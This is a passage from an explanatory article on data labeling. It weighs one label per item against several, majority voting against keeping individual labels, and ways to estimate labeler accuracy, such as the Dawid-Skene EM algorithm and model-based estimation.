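Their example of how the type of model matters is a program that learns who counts as a senior citizen, where the true rule is that everyone over 65 does. If the program can only choose a cut-off age, some wrong labels among the 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds will hardly move the cut-off, and a larger sample will include more people near 65, who help to locate it. But if the program can divide ages into as many separate ranges as it likes, it can create a range for each wrong label and classify 43-year-olds as senior citizens.

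The VC dimension measures this difference by the largest number of items that a type of model can label in every possible way. A cut-off rule can put any one person on either side, but given two people of different ages, it can never call only the younger one a senior citizen, so its VC dimension is 1. (Lin and colleagues say 2, which would be right if the rule could also call everyone below the cut-off a senior citizen.) A program that can use any number of age ranges can match any set of labels, provided no two people are exactly the same age.

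In Aslam and Decatur's bound, the number of items that guarantees an error below ε is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{V}{\varepsilon^2\,(2M_k(p)-1)^2} \times \text{logarithmic terms},$$

where V is the VC dimension. The main part of this formula can't be the reason that the best number of labels per item rose with V. V multiplies the whole expression, so if the logarithmic terms didn't depend on label accuracy, the best k would be the same for every V. The shift comes from a logarithm that also contains label accuracy. That makes the bound fairly weak support for the idea, and their simulations are better evidence.

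The researchers generated two clouds of random points, one for each answer, with 50 features (measured properties) per point. The budget was 500 labels, with an accuracy of 0.75. They compared labeling each point once with taking a majority vote of up to three, five or seven labels per point, stopping once one answer had a majority, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

Single labeling was best for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and so separates the answers with a straight boundary, and for support vector machines, which were also fairly rigid in this setup. Decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and nearest-neighbor models did better with repeated labeling. Repetition also became more useful when Lin and colleagues made a given type of model more flexible. They let decision trees apply more tests in a row and gave logistic regression more features,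 each of which raises its VC dimension by one.

### Labeler accuracy and the size of the budget

In simulations with decision trees and 500 labels, Lin and colleagues found that votes of up to five or seven helped most when labelers were right 65% of the time, and votes of up to three helped most somewhere between 65% and 75%. They had expected the worst labelers to benefit most from repetition, but a majority vote of three raises an accuracy of 0.55 only to 0.575. It raises 0.75 to 0.844, and 0.95, which leaves little room for improvement, to 0.993.

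This is compatible with the earlier result that, when items are free, three votes lose the smallest share of the evidence as p nears one half, because that result measures evidence lost rather than model accuracy. At p = 0.55, 500 single labels provide only as much evidence as five error-free ones, so neither strategy can produce a good model and their accuracies must be close.

Lin and colleagues found that larger budgets favored single labeling over repeated labeling. With decision trees at most ten questions deep, repeated labeling led at first, but single labeling overtook it at about 60,000 labels when p was 0.75 and at about 4,000 when p was 0.55. The change came sooner at 0.55 because voting had gained less to begin with. With excellent labelers, single labeling led from the start.

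The limit of ten questions helps to explain the crossover at p = 0.75. The tree can sort items into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. With 500 labels, many groups contain only one or two items, so a single error can decide a group's answer. With 60,000 singly labeled items, the average group has nearly 60, and its answer is in effect a majority vote across similar items, in which the correct labels will usually outnumber the wrong ones. A tree with no limit could keep splitting until its groups were small again, so the figure of 60,000 may not apply to other models.

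### The twelve real datasets

The type of model also explains the original puzzle. Lin and colleagues had trained logistic regression on all 12 datasets, which had between 4 and 54,877 features, with a budget equal to half the number of available items. When labelers were right 55% of the time, repeated labeling won on all five datasets with 100 or more features and none of the other seven, which had 60 or fewer. Repeated labeling did better when labelers were right 75% of the time, but single labeling still won on some datasets.

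The clean split at 100 features rests on few cases. Two of the five datasets are versions of the same one, with and without added noise. Each had a budget of about 300 labels, which at p = 0.55 are worth only three error-free labels, so the models probably did little better than guessing under either strategy. The agreement with the simulations makes the explanation more convincing than these 12 results alone would.

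In a footnote, Lin and colleagues report that when they trained decision trees on the same datasets, repeated labeling nearly always worked better than labeling more items, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. Cleaner labels made up for some of the trees' weakness, but using a less flexible model helped more. A team can change its model without buying more labels, so it makes sense to try that before paying for a second label on every item.

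### Why the results are compatible

Sheng and colleagues concluded that repeated labeling belongs in every data miner's repertoire, while Lin and colleagues concluded that it shouldn't be the default. Their experiments hardly conflict. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, often with labelers who were right 60% of the time, and many of their tests included the cost of acquiring items. Lin and colleagues' simulations also favor repeated labeling for decision trees when the budget is small, even if items are free. Their case for single labeling rests mainly on results with simpler models, very accurate labelers and large budgets.

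The budgets also explain an apparent disagreement about learning curves. In the 2008 experiments repeated labeling did well once the curve had flattened, which would suggest repeating more as a project grows. But a curve that is nearly flat over a few thousand noisy labels can keep climbing for a long time. The mushroom dataset has 8,124 items, of which about 5,700 were available for training, so single labeling ran out of mushrooms long before 60,000 labels. Nobody could have seen a crossover that late in those experiments. (Large neural networks complicate the picture again, and the evidence on them came later.)

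### What the simulated labelers leave out

Both groups gave every simulated labeler in an experiment the same accuracy. Snow and colleagues found that real workers differ a great deal. Some were very accurate, others were careless, and a few gave answers that were close to noise. A small number of workers also did much of the labeling, so one bad worker could affect a large part of a dataset.

Unequal skill alone changes the accuracy of a majority vote very little. Sheng and colleagues give a formula for three labelers whose accuracies are evenly spaced. If they are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three labelers at 70%. The best labeler is still more accurate than the majority, so a team that knew who that was could get better labels at a third of the price by using only that person. Repeated labels can help identify the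 best labeler, because they show which workers often disagree with the rest. For this reason, Lin and colleagues expect repetition to be worth more when workers' skills vary and nobody knows them in advance.

The simulations also assumed that every item was equally hard and every error independent, which made both strategies look better than they are. When labelers make the same mistakes, voting is less useful, and the mistakes don't cancel out across similar items with one label each.

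Every simulated question also had one right answer. Ipeirotis and colleagues mention a racy celebrity gossip site that might belong in either an "adult-only" or a "parental-guidance" category. They suggest that repeated labels could help there too, but none of their experiments included such a case.

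## Should several labels be merged by vote or kept separate?

When a team merges three labels per photograph by majority vote, it discards the record of which photographs its labelers disagreed on, which is part of the evidence it paid for.

The team could instead keep all three labels, most simply by putting each photograph into the training data three times, once with each label. Sheng and colleagues tried something similar with decision trees, giving an item one copy per distinct answer and weighting the copies by votes. Keeping the labels recovers some of the evidence that repeated labeling loses. For the awning pattern, at a labeler accuracy of 0.7, the signal stays at 0.4 of its true size instead of rising to 0.568 as it does with voting, but averaging three labels cuts the chance variation per photograph from 1 to about 0.44. The evidence is 1,000 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 364 units, compared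 with 323 for voting and 480 for single labeling.

| Labeler accuracy p | 3,000 photographs, one label | 1,000 photographs, three separate labels | 1,000 photographs, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 480 | 364 | 323 |
| 0.8 | 1,080 | 628 | 627 |
| 0.9 | 1,920 | 842 | 891 |

With poor labelers, voting causes nearly all of the loss. With good ones, most of the loss comes from having fewer photographs, and voting does slightly better than keeping the labels separate because it removes most of the remaining errors. The two methods do equally well when labelers are about 80% accurate with three labels per item, or about 69% accurate with nine. A learner that knew the labelers' accuracy could do slightly better than either method by giving unanimous answers more weight.

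### When disagreement carries information

That calculation assumes that every photograph is equally hard, so votes split only by chance. But real labelers disagree more about some items than others. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) analyzes a model in which disagreement shows how close an item is to the boundary between two answers.

In the basic version of their model, all labelers judge an item by the same weighted sum of its features. If x is the list of features and w the list of weights, a labeler answers yes with probability

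$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}.$$

When the sum w·x is zero, the item is on the boundary and labelers split evenly. At a sum of 0.85, about 70% answer yes, and at 2.2 about 90% do. The correct answer is yes whenever the sum is positive.

A model that learns the weights w from labels can get their direction or their scale wrong. The direction, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, determines where the boundary lies, so an error in direction makes the model misclassify some items. An error in scale leaves the model's yes-or-no answers unchanged but distorts its probabilities. For example, doubling every weight turns a stated probability of 70% into 84%. Cheng and colleagues call the error in direction the classification error and the error in scale the calibration error.

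They compare two ways of fitting a logistic regression, one on all nk labels and one on the n majority answers. Their main results describe how the errors change with k when there are many items:

| | All labels kept separate | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model: variance of the direction | proportional to 1/(nk) | about 1/(n√k) |
| Correct model: scale | correct | too large, by a factor that grows as √k |
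| Wrong model: variance of the direction | about 1/n, however large k is | about 1/(n√k) |
| Wrong model: scale | off by a factor that stays bounded | too large, by a factor that grows as √k |

The first row implies that if the model is correct and the team trains on every label, only the total number of labels matters. Three labels on each of 1,000 items locate the boundary as precisely as one label on each of 3,000. With k votes per item, the variance at a fixed budget grows roughly as √k, so going from four votes to sixteen about doubles it.

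This seems to contradict the storefront calculation, where three separate labels gave 364 units and single labeling gave 480. The results differ because of how much the features explain. Knowing that a photograph contains an awning leaves much uncertainty about whether it shows a storefront, and all three labels depend on that same unknown fact. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the features determine exactly how likely a yes is, so a second label on the same item is as independent as a label on a new one. Real features usually fall between these two cases, where a second label is worth less than a label on a new item.

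### What voting throws away

The variance under voting falls only as 1/√k because a vote destroys most of the information in easy items. Statisticians measure how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. The table uses it to express a majority answer in terms of single labels, for items on which labelers are right with different probabilities:

| Labelers who are right about the item | Majority of 3 is worth | Majority of 9 is worth |
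|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 labels | 6.06 labels |
| 70% | 1.97 labels | 3.54 labels |
| 80% | 1.58 labels | 1.42 labels |
| 90% | 0.96 labels | 0.17 labels |

If 90% of labelers are right about an item, nine separate labels will typically include one dissenting vote, which helps show how far the item is from the boundary. The majority of nine is right 99.9% of the time, so it would almost always be the same if the item were much farther away. As the number of labels per item, k, grows, only items very close to the boundary still have uncertain majorities. With normally distributed features, about 1/√k of the items are that close, and the majority labels for the rest add almost no information.

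The loss therefore depends on how many items are near the boundary. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β. The probability that an item's labelers are within ε of an even split shrinks in proportion to ε to the power β, and the variance under voting is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\,k^{\,1-\beta/2}}.$$

Normally distributed features give β = 1 and the 1/√k in the table of results. If a large share of items are near toss-ups, β is close to 0 and voting loses little. At β = 2, extra votes no longer help, and above 2 they make the direction less reliable. With so few items near the boundary, many different straight lines separate the voted answers almost perfectly. In the logistic model, no method that uses only majority answers can improve on this rate.

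### Overconfidence

Majority voting changes the scale of the probabilities a model learns. If 70% of labelers would answer yes to each item in a group, the majority of nine labelers will be yes for about 90% of the items, so a model trained on majority answers learns to predict yes with a probability near 90%. With more votes per item, this probability rises toward 100%, although the labelers are as divided as before.

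If 70% of labelers answer yes and the model gives yes a probability of 90%, the model is overconfident by Cheng and colleagues' definition of calibration, under which the probability should predict what a labeler would answer. But if each item has a correct answer and the other 30% of labelers are careless, yes is almost always correct, and 90% is closer to the truth than 70%. The higher figure does more harm when the items are ambiguous, or when a reward model's scores depend on how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

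A user who has only the majority answers can't correct the scale. If three labelers are each right 70% of the time on an item, their majority answer is right 78.4% of the time, so it looks the same as a single answer from a labeler who is right 78.4% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that, for any scale and any number of labelers, some relation between the weighted sum and the labelers' answers would have produced the same voted data. To recover the right scale, a user has to know how many people voted on each item and how their accuracy depends on its difficulty. Even then, the estimate gets worse as more people vote on each item, because the majority answer becomes nearly certain for most items.

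### When the model of the labelers is wrong

The logistic formula says that labelers make almost no mistakes on very clear items. Real labelers sometimes press the wrong button, so their accuracy may level off at 95%. Some are also more careful than others. A model that assumes the wrong relation between difficulty and accuracy is misspecified. In that case, the variance of the direction learned from separate labels has the form

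$$\frac{1}{n}\left(A + \frac{V}{k}\right).$$

V reflects the chance variation in individual labels, which more labels average out. A reflects the mismatch between the model and the labelers. All the labels on an item share that mismatch, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. If A is a quarter of V, five labels per item cut the variance by 64% compared with one, but no number of labels would cut it by more than 80%. The formula resembles the one for average ratings, in which extra ratings of the same items reduce only the within-item variance.

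Voting avoids this limit. With many votes, nearly every item away from the boundary gets the correct answer, whether its labelers are right 80% or 95% of the time. The exact relation between difficulty and accuracy then matters only near the boundary, and the variance keeps falling as 1/√k. Cheng and colleagues see this as a reason to clean labels by voting when a team can't model its labelers well. They also show that a team can estimate the relation for each labeler and train on all the labels, which restores the faster 1/k rate if the estimates are good.

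When items are free and the budget is fixed at B = nk labels, repeated labeling at best ties with single labeling in these results, and it ties only if the model is correct and the team keeps every label. Keeping the labels separate gives a variance of (Ak + V)/B, which is smallest at k = 1. Voting gives a variance that grows as √k for large k.

### How far the theory reaches

All these rates describe a limit in which items far outnumber the weights the model has to learn. The simplest results also assume normally distributed features. More general versions still require the part of an item that determines its answer to be statistically independent of the rest of the item. Cheng and colleagues say the theory does not cover neural networks with more weights than training items.

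Their experiments come closer to ordinary practice. In one, 39 Mechanical Turk workers had labeled each of 108 photographs as an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, two similar blue birds. The researchers reduced each photograph to 25 features, trained logistic regressions on between 1 and 35 labels per photograph, and repeated this 100 times. Training on all the labels and training on majority votes both improved as labels were added, but training on all the labels gave clearly lower classification and calibration errors. The models had only about four photographs per weight, far from the limit that the theory describes.

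However, they counted a classification error whenever the model's answer differed from a worker's, whether or not it named the right bird. The experiment therefore shows that separate labels are better for predicting workers' answers. If most workers mistook a grosbeak for a bunting, a model that repeated the mistake would score well.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and merging the labels made little difference on the full set. When the researchers kept only the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, separate labels again did better than merged ones. This suggests that for most datasets of easy items, the choice matters mainly for a small minority of the items.

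The third experiment used 60,000 images in ten classes and simulated the labelers with a neural network whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. Training on all the labels beat majority voting and two more sophisticated ways of merging labels, which estimate how reliable each labeler is. But the researchers built the simulation so that their model of the labelers was exactly right. When they used the probabilities from those two methods as training targets, instead of only the most probable answer, the error fell. All three experiments compare ways of using the same labels, so they don't test whether the money would have been better spent on labeling new images.

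### Noisy labels and small numbers of labelers

Merging can also help when errors don't depend on an item's difficulty. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies labelers whose error rate depends only on the correct answer. It concludes that separate labels are better when labels are very noisy or there are few labelers, and merged labels are better otherwise.

When labels are very noisy, voting among three labels removes few errors, as in Lin and colleagues' simulations, so merging them discards two thirds of the labels for little gain. The squared-signal measure shows the same pattern for the storefront photographs.

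The theory in Wei and colleagues supports this conclusion less strongly than the agreement might suggest because, like Lin and colleagues' bound, it compares upper limits on the errors, not the errors themselves. Wei and colleagues' experiments test the conclusion more directly. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 40% of labels wrong, separate labels did better with three, five and nine labels per applicant, and majority voting did better with 15, 25 and 49. With 20% wrong, separate labels did better only with three. These results fit the theory well, but about 70% of the applicants have the same correct answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have been about 70% accurate, and most of the trained models scored between 62% and 73%. On two datasets with six and ten possible answers, separate labels did better throughout.

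The results with human labels are less clear. CIFAR-10N has three labels for each training image, and about 18% of the labels are wrong. With the standard training method, accuracy was 89.77% for separate labels and 89.52% for majority voting. Wei and colleagues count this as a win for separate labels, but they misread their significance test. Across their three training methods, a difference at least this large would arise about 71% of the time if the two approaches were equally good.

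CIFAR-10H gives better evidence, and it favors voting. Fewer than 10% of its labels are wrong. With the standard training method, voting was about one percentage point more accurate than keeping the labels separate at 5, 25 and 49 labels per image, and the two were within a third of a point at 9 and 15. Over all three training methods, the advantage of voting was statistically significant.

In Cheng and colleagues' theory, voting loses the most when items are easy. The two studies may seem to conflict, but they make different assumptions about what a dissenting vote means. Merging the votes discards useful information if the dissent shows that an item is near the boundary, but corrects an error if the dissent is only a slip. A team could check which is more common in its own data, for example by seeing whether labelers disagree repeatedly about the same kinds of items.

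### When merged labels find a rule that separate labels miss

In the results so far, training on separate labels eventually leads to the right boundary, even when the model is misspecified and progress is slow. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) shows that this depends on the assumptions about the features. Without them, a model trained on separate labels can stay at the wrong boundary no matter how many labels it gets.

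A simplified version of their example has two features: the size of the sign in a photograph, measured from a threshold, and the photograph's brightness, measured from the average. A photograph shows a storefront exactly when the sign is above the threshold, so brightness has no bearing on the correct answer. But labelers make fewer mistakes in bright photographs. Nearly all the training data consists of two kinds of photograph:

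| | Sign size | Brightness | Correct answer | Labelers who say storefront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | +2 | 0 | Storefront | 2/3 |
| Photograph B | −1 | +0.1 | No storefront | 1/3 |

Logistic regression fits the vote shares. To predict a probability of 2/3 on A, the weighted sum has to be 0.69, which requires a weight of 0.35 on sign size. On B the sum has to be −0.69, but sign size contributes only −0.35, so brightness has to supply the rest. Because B is only slightly brighter than average, this takes a weight of −3.5. Brightness is irrelevant, yet its weight is ten times as large in magnitude as that of sign size. The model still classifies A and B correctly. But a photograph with a sign size of +1 and a brightness of +0.5 gets a sum of about −1.4, so the model predicts no storefront, even though the sign size is well above the threshold and the photograph is easy to judge.

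More labels on A and B only confirm the shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so the weights don't change. A few other photographs in the training data won't change them much either. Cheng and Duchi prove that, for any loss function of the usual kind, some dataset makes the learned direction almost perpendicular to the correct one.

Majority voting fixes the problem if there are enough votes. The majority for A is then almost always yes, and for B almost always no, so the model no longer has to match probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If every item is on the correct side of the boundary, the model can keep improving its fit by increasing all its weights. Larger weights also increase the penalty for an item on the wrong side, so even the few other photographs are enough to rule out a boundary based on brightness.

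This result requires that a correct linear rule exist, and its proof lets the number of votes per item grow without limit. Cheng and Duchi don't say how many votes are enough in practice, and they call extending the results to finite numbers of votes an important open problem. In a simulation with three possible answers, they divided a fixed budget of 640,000 labels in ways ranging from one label on each of 640,000 items to 1,024 labels on each of 625. Labelers followed the logistic formula near the boundary but were less accurate than it predicts farther away. The learned rule approached the correct one as the number of votes per item grew. A budget that large leaves little random error, so bias from the wrong model matters more than it would in a small project.

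This finding limits the case for single labeling when items are free. Additional items reduce random error, but they can't correct a model that converges on the wrong boundary. A model flexible enough to represent how brightness affects labelers' accuracy might avoid misusing brightness and so find the right boundary. Lin and colleagues' experiments led to the opposite advice, because a less flexible model often did better.

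In ranking, it can help to merge labels into proportions, which a majority vote would discard. Suppose labelers compare three or more items two at a time, and the team wants to order the items by a score based on how often each one wins. Cheng and Duchi prove that no convex loss function (the bowl-shaped kind that is easiest to minimize) can guarantee the correct order if the model learns from one comparison at a time. But squared error is enough if the team collects at least as many comparisons per ranking as there are items, computes the win rates and trains on those.

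### Keeping the individual labels

The best way to summarize the labels depends on the labelers, the model and the purpose, and a team may know little about these when it collects the data. If it stores the individual labels, it can compare majority votes, vote shares and separate labels on held-out items, which it can't do with only the majority answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets should include the original noisy labels as a rule, since users can always clean them later.

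Vote counts are enough to train on the share of votes each label received. To estimate each labeler's accuracy, a user also needs to know which labels came from the same person. A random code for each labeler can show this without revealing a name. Storing this information costs almost nothing compared with buying the labels.

Many published datasets leave out the individual labels. Cheng and colleagues mention a collection of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases and a consensus of physicians determines the benign ones. The published data doesn't show how much the physicians disagreed. The creators of ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections, no longer have the individual labels, so nobody can test whether training on them would have worked better than training on the merged ones.

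## Can labeler accuracy be learned without labeling everything repeatedly?

The choice between one label and several depends heavily on labeler accuracy, p, which a team seldom knows in advance. The break-even cost ratio for three votes is about 1 at p = 0.7 and about 4 at p = 0.9. Repeated labels can help a team estimate p, because they show how often labelers disagree and who disagrees most. But labeling every item three times would spend the money before the team could use the estimate to decide how to allocate it.

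### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

The standard method comes from work on medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response.

Their model assigns each labeler a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the labeler gives each answer for each possible correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, the table reduces to two accuracies, one for items where the correct answer is yes and one for items where it is no. Separating them matters when one answer is rare, because a labeler who always gives the common answer would have high overall accuracy. The model also assumes that labelers err independently.

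If the team knew the correct answers, it could simply count each labeler's mistakes. If it knew the labelers' accuracies, it could work out the most probable answers. It knows neither, so the method alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each answer for each item, so that more accurate labelers have more influence.
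4. Estimate the accuracies again from these probabilities. If an item's answer is yes with probability 0.7, a labeler who said yes gets 0.7 of a correct answer for it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. As an example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 photographs, half of which show storefronts, and each is equally accurate on both kinds. All three agree on 39 photographs. On the other 61, one of them disagrees with the other two:

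| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs on which this labeler is outvoted | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| Accuracy estimated from the majority vote | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Accuracy after many rounds | 90% | 70% | 60% |

The majority vote overstates Ben's and Cara's accuracy, because their own votes help decide what counts as correct. The later rounds correct this. In this example, that takes roughly a hundred rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

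Given the final accuracies, Ana is right with probability 0.72 when outvoted, so the method overrules the majority on those 15 photographs. Its answers are right about 90% of the time, the same as Ana's labels alone, compared with 83% for majority voting.

Three labelers are enough here because their three agreement rates (66% for Ana and Ben, 58% for Ana and Cara, 54% for Ben and Cara) can be used to work out their three accuracies. Two labelers would give only one agreement rate. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the conditions for learning full confusion matrices. Three labelers who judge enough of the same items are sufficient under mild conditions. Data on pairs of labelers can be sufficient if, for each possible answer, some labelers almost never miss it. Some assumption about the labelers is always necessary, because accuracies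 of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 70% and 60%. Starting from the majority vote amounts to assuming that most labelers are usually right.

With many labels per item, the gain over voting can be large. In results compiled by Ibrahim and colleagues, the method cut the error rate from 21.3% to 12.0% on the 108 photographs of buntings and grosbeaks, which had 39 labelers. On 800 questions about whether one text follows from another, it cut the rate from 10.3% to 7.3%. Few projects can afford that much repetition, though, and the gain is often small with the usual three to five labels per item.

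With one label per item, the method fails completely. The majority answer for each item is just its only label, so every labeler agrees with the provisional answer on every item they labeled. The algorithm then estimates that all labelers are perfect and stops.

### Using the model as another labeler

*Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes a way to estimate labeler accuracy without repeated labels, for teams that are training a model anyway. If the model is trained on everyone's labels, its prediction for a photograph depends mostly on how other people labeled similar photographs, so it can be used in place of a second person's label.

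Their algorithm first trains a model on the labels as they are. It then runs the model on the training items and estimates each labeler's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, which it treats as correct. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each answer for each item, then trains the model again with those probabilities as weights. If a labeler seems to be right 90% of the time, their label "storefront" becomes a target of 90% storefront and 10% no storefront, assuming both answers are equally common. A label from someone who seems to guess becomes 50% and 50%, which gives the model no information about the right answer. The cycle can continue, but two rounds of training were enough in their experiments.

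This works even if the model is imperfect. Suppose it is right on 90% of the photographs and its errors are unrelated to the labelers'. A labeler who is always right will agree with it 90% of the time, one who is right 80% of the time will agree 74% of the time, and one who guesses will agree 50% of the time. Agreement with the model therefore ranks the labelers correctly, though it understates the differences in their accuracy.

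The comparison is reliable only if each labeler does enough items. An agreement rate of 74% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points after 100 items and 14 points after 10. An error of 14 points is too large to distinguish a good labeler from a mediocre one, so the method suits a project with a few busy labelers better than one with thousands of occasional ones.

It also depends on the model not memorizing its training labels. A model flexible enough to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, would match every labeler's answers, and the algorithm would again estimate that all the labelers are perfect. Khetan and colleagues therefore require a model that fits correct labels well and wrong ones badly.

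### The threshold of 0.825

Khetan and colleagues also prove a result about budgets. For N labels in total and k labels per item, the trained model's error exceeds that of the best model of its type by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{1-2\beta_k}\,\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}},$$

leaving out a term for the level of confidence. V is the VC dimension, and $\beta_k$ is the average probability that an item's wrong answer still has after k labels. More labels per item raise √k but lower $\beta_k$. If all labelers have the same accuracy p, then $\beta_1$ = 2p(1−p), and the first factor for single labeling is 1/(2p−1)². At p = 0.9 this factor is 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three, so the limit favors single labeling. At p = 0.7 it is 6.25 for one and 4.67 for three, so the limit favors repetition. Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per item is the best choice when accuracy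 is at least 0.825.

That figure comes from comparing upper bounds, and it probably reflects the proof more than the labelers. When all labelers are equally accurate and each item has one label, every label gets the same weight, so the algorithm picks the same model as ordinary training would. The older theory of random errors then applies, in which the error grows as 1/(2p−1) rather than its square. The theorem therefore makes single labeling look worse than it is, especially when p is low.

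The theorem also assumes a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, fresh data for each round, and a very large number of labels. Taken literally, its constants require more than 50,000 labels from each of 1,000 workers. In the experiments, the simulated workers each gave 500 to 1,200 labels, and one label per item was best at accuracies far below 0.825.

### Experiments with fixed budgets

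Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers labeling CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In the budget experiment, each worker had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise picked one of the ten classes at random, so only about 28% of the labels were correct. With the total number of labels fixed, their algorithm did best with one label per image. A model trained with the Dawid-Skene estimates improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, but it never matched their algorithm's performance with one.

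A rough count explains both results. Reliable workers supply about 10,000 of the 50,000 labels. With one label per image, those labels cover 10,000 different images. With five per image, there are only 10,000 images, and about 6,700 of them have a label from at least one reliable worker. Spreading the labels out is therefore better if the algorithm can identify the reliable workers. The Dawid-Skene method can't do this at k = 1, so it treats the 10,000 reliable labels and the 40,000 random ones alike, and repeated labeling improves its results until it can distinguish the workers.

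Single labeling again gave the lowest error in the larger ImageNet experiment, which used 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated workers, with between one and nine labels per image. At nine labels per image, the budget covered only about 133,000 images.

These simulated workers were either perfect or useless on any given class, which made them about as easy to tell apart as workers could be. The third experiment used human labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. Each image had labels from about nine workers. Khetan and colleagues counted one worker's marks for one image as one label, kept the budget at 35,000 labels, and varied the number of labels per image, k, from 1 to 7. One label per image was again best, and their algorithm clearly beat both majority voting and Dawid-Skene when there were few labels per image.

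With all nine labels on every image, the difference nearly disappeared. Majority voting reached an F1 score of 0.433, Dawid-Skene 0.447 and the new algorithm 0.451. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false reports, and a perfect model scores 1. Training on the final, corrected annotations gave 0.512, so estimating the workers' accuracy recovered only about a fifth of the F1 that majority voting lost to label errors.

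These results qualify the earlier finding that repeated labeling is worth more when workers vary in accuracy and nobody knows which workers are accurate. That finding holds if repeated labeling is the only way to learn how accurate each worker is.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies a related idea to chatbot users, who are sometimes shown two answers to their own question and asked to click the better one. Only one person judges each pair, so there are no other labelers to compare with. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users might pick the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, for example, while a user who clicks at random would pick it 50% of the time. After 50 choices, the standard error of a user's rate is 6 or 7 percentage points, which is usually small enough to distinguish the two kinds of user.

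In one experiment, researchers simulated 400 users with 50 choices each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a chatbot on those users' choices. The trained chatbot's answers beat those of the original chatbot in 64% to 73% of comparisons, one to six percentage points more than without the filter. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model. However, all the simulated users shared one taste. A real user who carefully and consistently preferred the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and the filter would discard that person's choices.

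### Labeling a small sample twice

If a team only needs to know how accurate its labelers are on average, it can label most items once and a small random sample twice, with a different person giving the second label. For a yes-or-no question and independent labelers of equal accuracy, two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate A is therefore

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A - 1 = (2p-1)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

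If two labelers agree on 73% of items, then 2A − 1 is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and p is about 0.84. The quantity 2A − 1 equals (2p − 1)², which is the evidence one label provides relative to an error-free label. At 73% agreement, one label therefore provides 0.46 times as much evidence as an error-free one.

With 3,000 labels, the storefront team could label 2,400 photographs once and 300 twice. It would cover 2,700 photographs instead of 3,000, and it would learn p to within a few points, unless its labelers are poor:

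| Agreement on 300 items | Implied accuracy p | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.60 | 0.50–0.70 |
| 58% | 0.70 | 0.61–0.76 |
| 73% | 0.84 | 0.80–0.87 |
| 82% | 0.90 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 90.5% | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |

An accuracy interval of 0.80 to 0.87 is often narrow enough to decide how many labels to collect per item. If accuracy is 0.80, three votes per item beat single labeling by the squared-signal measure when an item costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label. If accuracy is 0.87, the threshold is about 3.0 times. A team whose items cost less than 1.7 times as much as a label can therefore keep labeling each item once, wherever in the interval the true accuracy lies.

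If the team pairs labelers at random, the formula gives roughly their average accuracy, even when they differ in skill. Identifying the weaker labelers requires enough doubly labeled items from each person to estimate their accuracy separately.

Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, used this kind of inference on a dataset in which people judge which of two story summaries is more like a third. Two labelers agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%, which gives an accuracy of 79% under the formula. The researchers estimated 78% because they also accounted for the labelers' tendency to choose the first story, which happened 58% of the time. They inferred that an answer on which two labelers agree is right almost 92% of the time, and that the released labels are about 89% accurate overall. They regard 89% as an upper limit because their assumptions that labelers are equally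 skilled and items equally difficult don't fully hold. They kept only items on which two language models disagreed, so the labelers might do better on ordinary stories.

They also report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Their alpha was 0.33. When two answers are equally common, alpha is nearly the same as 2A − 1, so an alpha of 0.33, though it looks poor, means that each label is worth a third of an error-free one.

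### What agreement can hide

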